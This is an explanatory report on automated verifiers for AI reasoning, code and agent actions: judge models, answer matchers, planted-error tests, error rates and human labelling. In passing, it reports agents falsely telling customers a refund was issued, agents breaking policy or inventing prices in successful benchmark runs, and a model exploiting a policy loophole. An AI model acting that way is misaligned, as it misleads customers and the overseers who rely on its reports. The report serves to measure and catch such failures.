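# Automated verifiers for AI reasoning, code and agent actions in companies

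## What an automated verifier does and how its errors are counted

An automated verifier takes a task and an AI system's output and judges whether the output is correct, with either a verdict or a score. It can be a short program, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, a language model, or a combination of these. Companies build verifiers because AI systems now produce more calculations, code and finished business tasks than staff can check by hand.

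The output of an AI model can look finished and still be wrong. A model may work out the cost of refinancing a loan in nine steps and reach the wrong figure because it miscounted the days of interest. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, may submit a change to the billing software that fails for customers who pay in yen. Another agent, handling a refund, may read the complaint, look up the order, call the payment system and tell the customer that the money is on its way, even though it never issued the refund.

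### What goes in and what comes out

A verifier receives the task, the output and usually some further material, such as a known correct answer, a test suite, the refund policy, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. It returns either a pass or fail, or a score that someone converts to a pass or fail by choosing a threshold. A language model that does this job is called a judge model. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the judge's verdict as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation and C is its context. A fact that appears in neither x nor C can influence the verdict only if the model learned it in training.

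An outcome check looks only at the final result, such as the loan figure or the state of the payments table after the agent has finished. A process check looks at the steps that led there. The two can give different verdicts, because two slips in the loan calculation may cancel out, or an agent may pay the right refund after skipping the identity check. Whether passing such a result counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that if the aim is valid reasoning, the verifier should fail a right answer reached through flawed steps.

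Good steps do not guarantee a good result either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that the quality of a model's legal reasoning was essentially unrelated to whether its prediction matched the court's decision. The result depends much more directly on the steps in a loan calculation than in a court case, so the finding applies mainly to work that involves judgement.

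### Four kinds of evidence

A verifier can base its verdict on a known answer, execution, a formal proof, or a model's reading of the output. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 90 benchmarks for AI agents and arrived at a similar division. Most of those benchmarks used one kind of evidence per task, while real company work usually needed several.

If someone in finance has already worked out the figure for the loan question, comparing an answer with that figure almost completely settles whether it is right. The remaining difficulty is mostly format. A program that compares text will mark "0.5" wrong if the known answer is written as "1/2", even though they are the same number. A match also doesn't show how the answer was reached. This check can't be used for new work, which is most of what a company delegates, because nobody has the answer yet.

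Execution means running something and observing what happens. For the billing change, this means running a test suite. For the refund, it could mean querying the database for the payment. Execution shows how the system behaved on the inputs tested, but not how it would behave on others. The test can also contain the same mistake as the program. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, describes a test that kept passing despite a faulty multiplication instruction. The test used the same wrong index formula to write to arrays and read from them, so each read went to the same wrong location as the corresponding write.

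A formal proof covers all inputs. Software such as Lean checks each step mechanically, and a proof that passes establishes its formal statement. But Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean doesn't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. For example, an engineer might prove that no refund exceeds the original payment but forget that the two amounts may be in different currencies. The proof would be valid, but the system could still refund more than the customer paid.

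A model's own reading is the most flexible of the four. It can assess the tone of the agent's message to the customer, which no test suite will do. But it may have only the text to go on. If the transcript ends with "your refund has been issued" and the payments table holds no such refund, a judge that sees only the transcript cannot detect this. This can lead to what You et al. call "hallucinated correctness", where a judge rewards an answer for looking right. Their remedy is to give the judge tools to query the database or run the code before it decides, which in practice adds one of the other kinds of evidence.

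Judges can also accept outdated facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, then retrained them on a changed version of each fact. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but they often accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify a statement. A judge trained on two versions of a refund policy might also accept both, which is a good reason to put the current policy in the prompt.

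How accurately a model judges work by reading it depends heavily on the material. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges classified 96 to 97% of all items correctly but only 62 to 66% of the ambiguous ones, depending on how detailed the prompt was. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that the best scores for judging research agents' work were 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on the quality of the final report.

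Judge models began as a way to grade chat answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked strong language models to compare two answers or grade one. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the performance gap between the two chat models widened, so easy pairs raised the overall figure. The experts were also stating which answer they preferred, so these results don't directly measure how well a judge model can check whether a loan figure is right.

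### Why there is usually no oracle

In software testing, a test oracle is the source used to decide whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns false. To confirm that this is correct, the tester must know that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. For most real programs, testers have no such source ready, and they call this the oracle problem.

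Mughal and Bilal stress that the term "LLM as a judge" describes only how a verdict is produced, which gives no reason to trust it. The judge may be applying a written specification, criteria that a person supplied, or only what it learned in training. Just over half of the 83 studies in their review reached verdicts with no specification. They suggest asking what one would point to if somebody challenged the verdict.

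The company might have little to check the refund decision against. A full refund, a partial one and store credit may all be defensible, and two managers may disagree about what to offer a loyal customer who missed the deadline by a day. The same problem arises in software. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single true oracle for a system, since one engineer's idea of correct behaviour may differ from another's.

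For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in production or pilot use. Coding agents were a rare case in which compilers and tests could check outputs quickly. For an AI agent used in insurance, feedback came much later, through financial losses and delayed patient approvals. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of benchmark tasks with expected outputs. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used judge models and 42% used rules. These percentages are rough because the answers date from 2025 and come largely from the researchers' own networks. Lu, Xu and colleagues found similar results in a survey of 27 AI product companies, a quarter of which had no explicit evaluation criteria.

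### Two errors and many names for them

A verifier makes an error when it passes an incorrect output (a false acceptance) or fails a correct one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it fails.

Research papers mostly use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but their definitions differ. For Gupta and Joshi, a positive is an output that the verifier accepts, so a false positive is a bad output that it accepted. In *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), a positive is a flag, so a false positive is a valid claim that the checker flagged. Software testers often use the second definition too. *Harden and Catch*, for example, calls a test a true positive when it fails and should fail. A verifier with "5% false positives" may therefore accept one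 bad output in 20, or reject one good output in 20.

Precision and recall have the same ambiguity, because both depend on which class is counted. For flags, precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of faulty outputs that the verifier flags. For passes, precision is the share of passed outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct outputs that pass. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, counting passes. Nearly every answer these checkers pass is correct, but they reject 7 to 14% of correct answers on average.

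Now take a verifier with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%, and give it 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty. It flags 90 of the faulty outputs and passes the other 10. It also flags 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which is 45. That makes 135 flags, of which 90, or 67%, are right. (It passes 865 outputs in all, so the raw pass rate is 86.5% when the true share of correct outputs is 90%, and anyone who reports the raw figure needs to correct it.)

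The same verifier's results look very different if only 1% of outputs are faulty. For this case, the table uses 10,000 outputs to keep the number of faulty ones at 100.

| | 1,000 outputs, 10% faulty | 10,000 outputs, 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Faulty outputs passed | 10 | 10 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 45 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 15% |
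| Share of passed outputs that are correct | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The verifier is the same, but it now checks many more correct outputs that it could wrongly flag, so a reviewer opens 6.5 flagged outputs for each fault found.

Accuracy does not show this. If 1% of outputs are faulty, a verifier that passed everything would be 99% accurate, more than the example verifier. To correct for this, Davidson and colleagues subtract the accuracy of always guessing the more common class from a verifier's accuracy. The example verifier then scores +4.5 points in the first case and −4 in the second. It is still worth using in the second case if a missed fault costs far more than a wasted review, because it catches 90 of every 100 faults.

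Cohen's kappa makes a related correction. It takes the observed agreement between two raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could remain:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

In the first case, the verifier's verdict matches the truth on 94.5% of outputs. Chance alone would produce 79.2% agreement, because most outputs are correct and the verifier marks most outputs as correct, so kappa is 0.74. In the second case, chance agreement is 93.3% and kappa drops to 0.25.

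Kappa can therefore be low even when raw agreement is high, for people as well as machines. The three human annotators in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* had high raw agreement, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 to 0.14. Agreement among several judges also doesn't show that they are right. Three judge models in the paper agreed with one another much more, at 0.41, but their pattern of judgments differed from the human one.

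Youden's J is 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate, here 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85. A verifier that does no better than guessing scores 0. J does not depend on the share of faulty outputs, which makes it convenient for comparing verifiers across tasks. But it gives the two error rates equal weight. A verifier that accepts 15% of faulty outputs and never rejects a correct one also scores 0.85, and a company that pays out refunds might much prefer one verifier to the other.

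### When checking is easier than producing

A verifier is worth having only if checking takes less effort or is more reliable than doing the work again, which is often the case. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can be infeasible, but multiplying a proposed set of factors to check them is quick. Davidson and colleagues call this the computational form of the gap between producing and checking. They also describe a factual form, since recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and an aesthetic form, since readers can admire prose they could not write. In their experiments on facts, models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it.

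The advantage is greatest when the question is narrow. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a system of cooperating agents, warns against asking a checker of similar ability to solve the whole problem again, because that introduces a second chain of errors. Its checkers instead look for counterexamples, confirm single dates, numbers and formulas, or test whether the output meets the required format. They also work in a separate context from the main agent, since a checker that reads the agent's whole history tends to adopt the agent's assumptions. For the loan, a checker might be asked about the day count, for example, rather than asked to redo the refinancing from scratch.

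Some of the evidence that models check steps better than they write them is weaker than it looks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a checker that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps that were correct, so the result shows only that these models did better than approving everything.

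Checking is also sometimes no easier than doing the work. Confirming one reported security flaw in the billing change may take minutes, but confirming that there are no flaws means considering every possible input, even though a single careless line is enough to create one. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* notes that some false claims take as much expertise to catch as the right answer takes to produce. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses scientists who hand research to agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. Someone who checks a literature summary against the original papers does nearly as much thinking as they would have without the agent.

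A verifier's error rates also change with the problems and the generator, although the worked example held them fixed. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 models as both generators and verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. False rejections rose as problems got harder. False acceptances rose as the generators got better, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. The models in that study are now old, but Gupta and Joshi cite the same trend in a verifier that works without reference answers, whose false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the generator improved. A company that measures its verifier once and then upgrades the generator may be relying on an outdated error rate.

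A verifier's value also depends on which model's answers it checks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured what a verifier adds as the share of passed answers that are correct, minus the generator's accuracy. In the worked example, that is 98.8% − 90%, or 8.8 points. Models gained little from checking their own answers, and the stronger ones were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they or a closely related model had produced it. Verifiers from a different model family added the most, and verification helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions.

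## Deciding what counts as correct and labelling examples

Measuring the error rates in the previous section requires knowing which outputs are correct, so a company has to decide what "correct" means before it builds a verifier. The word can mean a right final answer, a valid argument, code that passes its tests, code that a maintainer would accept, or an action that company policy allows. One output can meet some of these standards and fail others.

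METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared two of these standards for code. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. After allowing for noise in the reviews, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes. Some had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. The agents date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result is better evidence of how the two standards differ than of what agents can do.

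The gap can be just as wide for agents that act in business systems. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. They gave a judge model the company policy and the full transcript of each run, and asked it to look for violations. Depending on the agent and the setting, 27 to 78% of the successes contained at least one violation, such as a disallowed action or an invented price. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% on the benchmark's own standard and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 61%. When a success also had to be free of violations, Mistral's score fell to 16% and Kimi's to 27%. The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. They checked only flagged cases, so any violations that the judge missed would make the true share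 higher.

Sometimes an output that fails the written standard is arguably better than one that meets it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but got the customer a better result. Whether an agent may use such loopholes is a business decision that someone has to make before a verifier can apply it.

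### Writing criteria for one refund request

Suppose a customer bought headphones for €80 on 1 March, received them on 5 March and asked for a refund on 2 April because one side had stopped working. The policy allows refunds "within 30 days". The written criteria should cover the starting facts, the required outcome, permitted variation, forbidden behaviour and the evidence a verifier needs.

| Part | For the headphones |
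|---|---|
| Starting facts | One order for €80, delivered on 5 March, with no earlier refund; the policy in force on 2 April |
| Required outcome | Exactly one new refund of €80 to the card that paid for the order |
| Permitted variation | €80 of store credit if the customer asks for it; any polite wording; lookups in any order |
| Forbidden behaviour | Paying before checking the customer's identity; changing another order; telling the customer about a rule that doesn't exist |
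| Evidence needed | The payments table before and after the run, the log of tool calls, and the messages |

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tell their judge to trust tool results and database records but not the agent's claims. Cao and colleagues likewise score the agent's actions separately from its statements about the policy, because an agent can pay the right amount and still misinform the customer.

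A criterion is easier to check if it covers only one thing. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) uses the form "When (condition), the agent shall (observable behaviour)", as in "When issuing a refund, the agent shall first confirm the customer's identity." If the agent never issues a refund, this criterion doesn't apply, and the verifier shouldn't count it as a pass. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) uses plain notes such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A judge checks each note against the log several times, and the majority verdict counts. This saves a company from writing a separate check for every system, but the judge relies on the log and can't check the payments table itself.

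Vague criteria cause trouble because the judge has to supply the missing detail. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of "uses the SDK correctly", where SDK means a software development kit. A judge with an incomplete knowledge of the kit will pass incomplete code. Judges can also misread criteria that are clear. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found two main errors: judges accepted partial evidence as full compliance, and they added requirements that nobody had written. The row on permitted variation helps with the second, for example if a judge thinks that every refund needs an apology. (Rubrics for agents get a fuller treatment in a later section.)

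Anthropic suggests asking whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also recommends a reference solution, a known good output that passes every check, to show that the task is possible and the checks work. Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on 300 generated scenarios that had already passed an automated quality filter. They had experts review runs by an agent that knew the expected results, then corrected about 50 scenarios and discarded 42, so nearly a third had a problem. Checks borrowed from elsewhere need the same scrutiny. OpenAI points out that tests written for one specific code change can be too strict as a general standard.

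### Labelling real cases and validating the judge

The next step is to collect cases. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in the bug tracker or support queue. The set should include requests that the agent ought to refuse, because otherwise a verifier that approves every refund will get a perfect score. Past failures help reveal faults in the criteria, but estimating the verifier's error rate in ordinary use requires a random sample of ordinary cases.

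Two or more qualified people then label each case without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's. For the headphones, one labeller passes the refund because the request came 28 days after delivery, and the other fails it because the request came 32 days after purchase. Both readings fit the policy, because "within 30 days" could count from either date. The policy's owner has to choose a starting point, such as the delivery date, and add it to the criteria. The labellers then recheck every earlier case in which the date matters. If they disagree only because one of them overlooked a line in the log, that labeller corrects the label and the criteria stay the same.

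The team should calculate agreement from the verdicts people gave before they discussed them, since discussion tends to remove disagreement. It should also set aside some labelled cases before anyone adjusts the judge's prompt. Each adjustment fits the prompt more closely to the cases people are looking at, so the judge's score on those cases will overstate how well it does on new ones.

Tan and colleagues used this approach to validate a judge that determined which instructions in an agent's reference documents a run had tested, and whether the agent had followed them. They sampled 359 of 5,298 instruction-run pairs. Two people independently labelled each pair as not covered, pass or fail, and agreed on 343 (Cohen's kappa 0.924), which showed that the criteria were clear enough. The judge then labelled the same sample and matched the human labels on 294 pairs, or 82% (kappa 0.695). After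 this check, they finalised the prompt and ran the judge on the full set.

In the same comparison, the judge's labels differed from people's 11% of the time on the simpler question of whether a run had tested an instruction at all. By the judge's labels, the five agents' runs tested between 39% and 46% of the instructions. The finding that more than half went untested looks fairly safe, but the judge's errors could account for the small differences between agents.

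### Experts, production records and planted errors

Expert labels are expensive, and experts are not always consistent. METR mixed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in with the AI-written ones. The maintainers, who didn't know which were which, accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. They rated these changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. The reviewers also lacked some of their usual automated checks, which may explain some of the rejections. To adjust for the 68% baseline, METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by it, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

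The same result is a reason for caution about labels from production records. Whether the project merged a change and whether a maintainer would accept it differed for about a third of the changes. In customer service, the equivalent records are refunds that the accounts department reversed and tickets that customers reopened. These records cost little to collect and come from real use, but Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Complaints are also more likely to reveal underpaid refunds than overpaid ones, because a customer owed €80 will complain about receiving €8 but may well keep quiet about receiving €800. The absence of a complaint is therefore poor evidence that a refund was correct. Production records are more useful for finding cases that experts should label than as labels themselves.

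The third source is planted errors. Someone damages a correct output in a known way, so no expert has to find the mistake. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) inserted one surplus bracket into code samples, which is enough to stop a program from running. The judge accepted 84.1% of the samples before the damage and 60.2% after it. Planted errors can also isolate one skill. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used mathematical solutions with damaged reasoning but correct final answers, so a judge could reject them only by assessing the reasoning.

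*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) applies the idea to agents by taking a correct trajectory, the full record of an agent's run, and damaging it in one of nine ways. The examples here show what each kind of damage would look like in a refund.

| Damage | Example |
|---|---|
| Change an argument | The refund call asks for €83 instead of €80 |
| Swap one tool for another | The agent calls the order lookup where it should issue the refund |
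| Insert a made-up tool call | The agent calls a warranty tool that doesn't exist |
| Remove a required argument | The refund call has no order number |
| Add a nonsense argument | The refund call includes "colour: 7" |
| Drop a step before the last one | The identity check is missing |
| Alter a tool's result | The order lookup returns €18 |
| Stop halfway | The run ends after the order lookup |
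| Append repeated steps | The agent looks up the order three more times |

The judge sees the original and the damaged version in both orders and picks the better one. The repeated steps test whether the judge just picks the longer run. KC reports judge results only for text answers. On these, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, picked the undamaged answer 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. These figures are rough because there were only ten original answers per language.

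A damaged example can also be worse than the original without being incorrect. The refund with the nonsense argument still goes through if the payment system ignores unknown arguments, and three extra lookups harm nobody. A company that wants pass or fail labels therefore has to check that each kind of damage breaks one of its criteria. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) does a similar check, using a model to discard planted edits that aren't substantive errors. The company also needs undamaged copies to reveal false rejections. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used one clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with planted errors, ranging from subtle to blatant.

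Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. A refund call for €83 stands out when the rest of the transcript mentions €80. But an agent that has misread the policy will usually quote the wrong rule, apply it and explain it, so its messages look consistent. In the airline cases Cao and colleagues examined, misstatements of policy made up 26 to 48% of the violations, depending on the agent. None of the nine kinds of planted error changes what the agent tells the customer about the rules, and KC acknowledges that the method doesn't cover subtler faults.

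Copying the natural types of error may not be enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested training on planted arithmetic errors that covered nearly all of the mistakes a model made by itself. The training still didn't teach models to correct their own mistakes well. The study was about training rather than measurement, but it is a reason to doubt that a judge's score on planted errors will carry over to natural ones. Missing the €83 refund is enough to show that a judge isn't ready for use, but a judge that catches it still needs testing on real failures.

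Generated test sets can also contain errors that nobody planted. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a length limit that silently cut off one model's texts and created a false effect. Four further checks, including a larger sample and a replication, made the effect look more convincing. The researchers found the fault only when they read the texts.

### What human disagreement implies for the best possible score

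If labellers disagree, even a perfect verifier will sometimes contradict the label. To measure disagreement, Ma and colleagues had three experts independently label the same 100 agent runs as pass or fail, without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. The experts had exactly the same information as the judge, including its instructions, the completion criteria and the changes in the database, so any disagreement came from judgement. Two experts agreed on 89% of runs on average, with a kappa of 0.782. By majority vote, 44 runs passed and 56 failed.

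The researchers then compared four judge models with the majority label. The last column is calculated from their error rates.

| Judge model | Agreement | Kappa | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.709 | 3.6% | 27.3% | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.741 | 17.9% | 6.8% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.677 | 16.1% | 15.9% | 0.68 |
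| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.578 | 3.6% | 40.9% | 0.56 |

Ma and colleagues chose Claude 4.5 Sonnet because it accepted only 2 of the 56 failed runs, although it rejected 12 of the 44 good ones. Qwen had the higher kappa but accepted 10 failed runs. A company paying refunds might make the same choice. But 2 out of 56 is a small count, so Claude's true rate of accepting failed runs could plausibly be from under 1% to about 12%.

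A rough calculation suggests that most of the gap between the judge's 86% and 100% is the judge's own error rather than errors in the labels. If each expert errs independently on a share e of the runs, two experts disagree on 2e(1 − e) of them. Setting this equal to the observed 10.7% gives an e of about 5.7%, so a perfect verifier would agree with a single expert about 94% of the time. A majority of three is wrong only when at least two err, which happens in 3e²(1 − e) + e³ of runs, or about 0.9%. A perfect verifier would therefore match the majority about 99% of the time.

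The assumption of independence is the weak point, because people tend to disagree about the same cases. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five labellers agreed on only about a quarter of items, and the judge did better where the labellers agreed more. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about among themselves, which suggests that the text or the labelling instructions were ambiguous. A majority vote on such cases may only record which view was more common among those labellers.

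On disputed cases, a judge can look better than people if it is compared with the median of human ratings while people are compared with one another. A median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than another person's rating. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied ratings of how well commit messages, the short notes that accompany code changes, explain the reason for a change. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. On the half of the messages that divided six raters most, GPT-4 agreed with the raters' median at 0.63, while the raters agreed with one another at only 0.40. Comparing each rater with the median of the other five raised the human figure to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. Over all the messages, people were slightly ahead, at 0.78 to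 0.75.

Choosing cases because certain raters disagreed on them also lowers those raters' scores. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed summaries of code, that rater also "beat" the other two by a wide margin. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judges.

The comparison in *MM-ToolSandBox* has a milder form of the same problem. The kappa is 0.709 between the judge and the majority vote of three experts, and 0.782 between the experts themselves. It is easier to agree with a majority than with individual experts, so the judge is probably further behind the experts than the difference between the two figures.

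In the refund example, the team should therefore report the judge's score separately for the cases on which the labellers initially agreed. If the labellers still disagree about a case after the policy owner has clarified the rules, both verdicts may be defensible. The criteria can then permit both outcomes, or the verifier can send such cases to a person.

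## Checking mathematical answers and the steps behind them

Labellers rarely disagree about whether a calculation is right, which makes mathematics a good place to start building verifiers. If somebody already knows the correct answer, the verifier only has to compare the generator's answer with it. Otherwise, the verifier has to check the argument, which is much harder to do well.

### Comparing a final answer with a known one

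A rule-based matcher is a short program that finds the final answer in a response, usually by looking for a box or phrase specified in the prompt. It then converts that answer and the known correct answer to a standard form and tests whether they are equal. Math-Verify, a widely used open-source matcher, does this for mathematical expressions, so it can treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number.

Matchers like this almost never pass a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples such as an interval that ends in "∞" when the reference answer has "+∞". *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds "alpha" for "α" and "one hundred" for "100". In a long response, a model may also state one result, reconsider and state another, and the program can pick up the wrong one. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which compared five matchers partly by hand,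 warns that Math-Verify can still fail on problems with several answers.

How many correct answers a matcher rejects depends on the material. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested matchers on one model's answers to four sets of mathematics problems. Nearly every answer the matchers accepted was correct, but one matcher rejected 8 to 22% of the correct answers and another rejected 5 to 14%. *General-Reasoner* (2025) used 50,000 answers from a wider range of subjects, all judged correct by the model Gemini 2.0 Flash. A rule-based matcher accepted only 22.2% of them. Some of the answers it rejected may have been wrong, since Gemini's judgment was the only standard, but a model trained for matching accepted 78.7% of the same set. The rule-based matcher did worst on lists and free text.

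A trained matcher is a language model that reads the question, the whole response and the known answer, then outputs "correct" or "incorrect". To train theirs, Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 models to 24 benchmarks and had GPT-4o label each response twice. People labelled the harder mathematics and the cases where GPT-4o's two labels differed. Chen and colleagues then added equivalent forms of the answers to teach the matcher to ignore formatting.

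On mathematics problems from sources outside the training data, the 14-billion-parameter version of xVerify classified 95.7% of answers correctly, against 87.7% for Math-Verify. This gap understates the difference between them, because the published scores imply that only about a fifth of the answers were correct and that Math-Verify accepted little more than half of those correct answers. The smallest xVerify model, with 0.5 billion parameters, reached 91.9%. GPT-4o reached 94.8% with a plain prompt, and asking it to reason first didn't help.

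Trained matchers can be too strict as well. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested them on long responses to about 4,000 university and competition questions. One version of xVerify was 96% accurate in chemistry but only 83% in mathematics, where it accepted 54 to 65% of the correct answers, depending on the setting. In one of those settings, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B accepted 92% of the correct mathematical answers, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 78%, because it also accepted more wrong ones.

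Gupta and Joshi also describe verifiers with very different error rates. One language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a standard set of competition problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of solutions with planted errors but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

These error patterns suggest running the rules first and sending only the rejected answers to a model. The rules are nearly always right when they accept an answer, so the model's mistakes can affect only the answers the rules reject. Li and colleagues instead recommend filtering answers with a general model, then checking the remaining ones with a specialised matcher. That should reduce false acceptances, but a correct answer must now pass both models, so the specialised matcher's false rejections remain.

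Matching can be very accurate when designers tune it to one kind of question. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports 98.9% accuracy for a model that compares short answers to olympiad problems with reference answers. It also found that most models' short answers did not reliably show whether their reasoning was sound.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had people examine several models' responses to 2,500 questions in science and engineering. In 17% of the responses, the final answer was right but the derivation was flawed, so a verifier that only compares final answers would pass them.

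A flawed method matters more if the company will use it again. Suppose a model calculates February's interest on a loan by assuming the month always has 28 days. Its figure will match the known answer for 2027, but the same method will undercharge every borrower in February 2028.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,530 responses to test whether verifiers detect such flaws. They had one model judge each candidate response eight times and kept only the responses on which its verdicts differed, so the benchmark consists of hard cases. Eighteen experts then recorded whether each final answer was right and whether the whole solution was sound. The table shows how often some verifiers' verdicts matched the experts'.

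| Verifier | Final answer | Answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 67.7% | 65.9% |
| xVerify-9B-C | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning | 89.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning | 91.6% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 91.5% | 88.6% |

xVerify loses 13 points when the derivation counts, which is unsurprising for a model trained to compare answers. The models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict lost only three or four.

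Flawed derivations are more common on harder problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read solutions from twelve open models and marked the first wrong step. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on primary-school problems, 18.8% on a standard set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer errors on the same problems.

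### Scoring each step

A process reward model takes a problem and a solution divided into steps, and scores each step, usually between 0 and 1. A threshold can turn these scores into a verdict. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the location of the error, and the solution as correct if no step does.

Another option is to combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution, by multiplying them or taking the lowest. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that they all are. But the product falls as solutions get longer. A 20-step solution in which every step scores 0.97 has a product of 0.54, almost the same as the 0.53 for a five-step solution with four steps at 0.97 and one doubtful step at 0.60. Their lowest scores, 0.97 and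 0.60, separate them clearly. But the lowest score doesn't reflect how many steps are doubtful, so a solution with six steps at 0.60 scores the same as a solution with one.

Length causes the same problem when the verifier passes or fails each step and one failed step fails the solution. If a verifier wrongly rejects each sound step 2% of the time, independently of the others, a sound 20-step argument has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of passing, so the verifier wrongly rejects it 33% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the verifier could reject no more than about one sound step in 390.

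If one of the 20 steps is wrong and the verifier catches wrong steps 80% of the time, it will flag the solution 86% of the time. The extra six points come from solutions where it misses the real error but flags a sound step. Anyone acting on those flags would change a correct step and leave the error in place. In practice, a verifier's mistakes aren't fully independent, since notation that leads it to reject one sound step may lead it to reject several in the same solution. This tends to concentrate the false rejections in fewer solutions, so the true share of correct solutions rejected may be below 33%.

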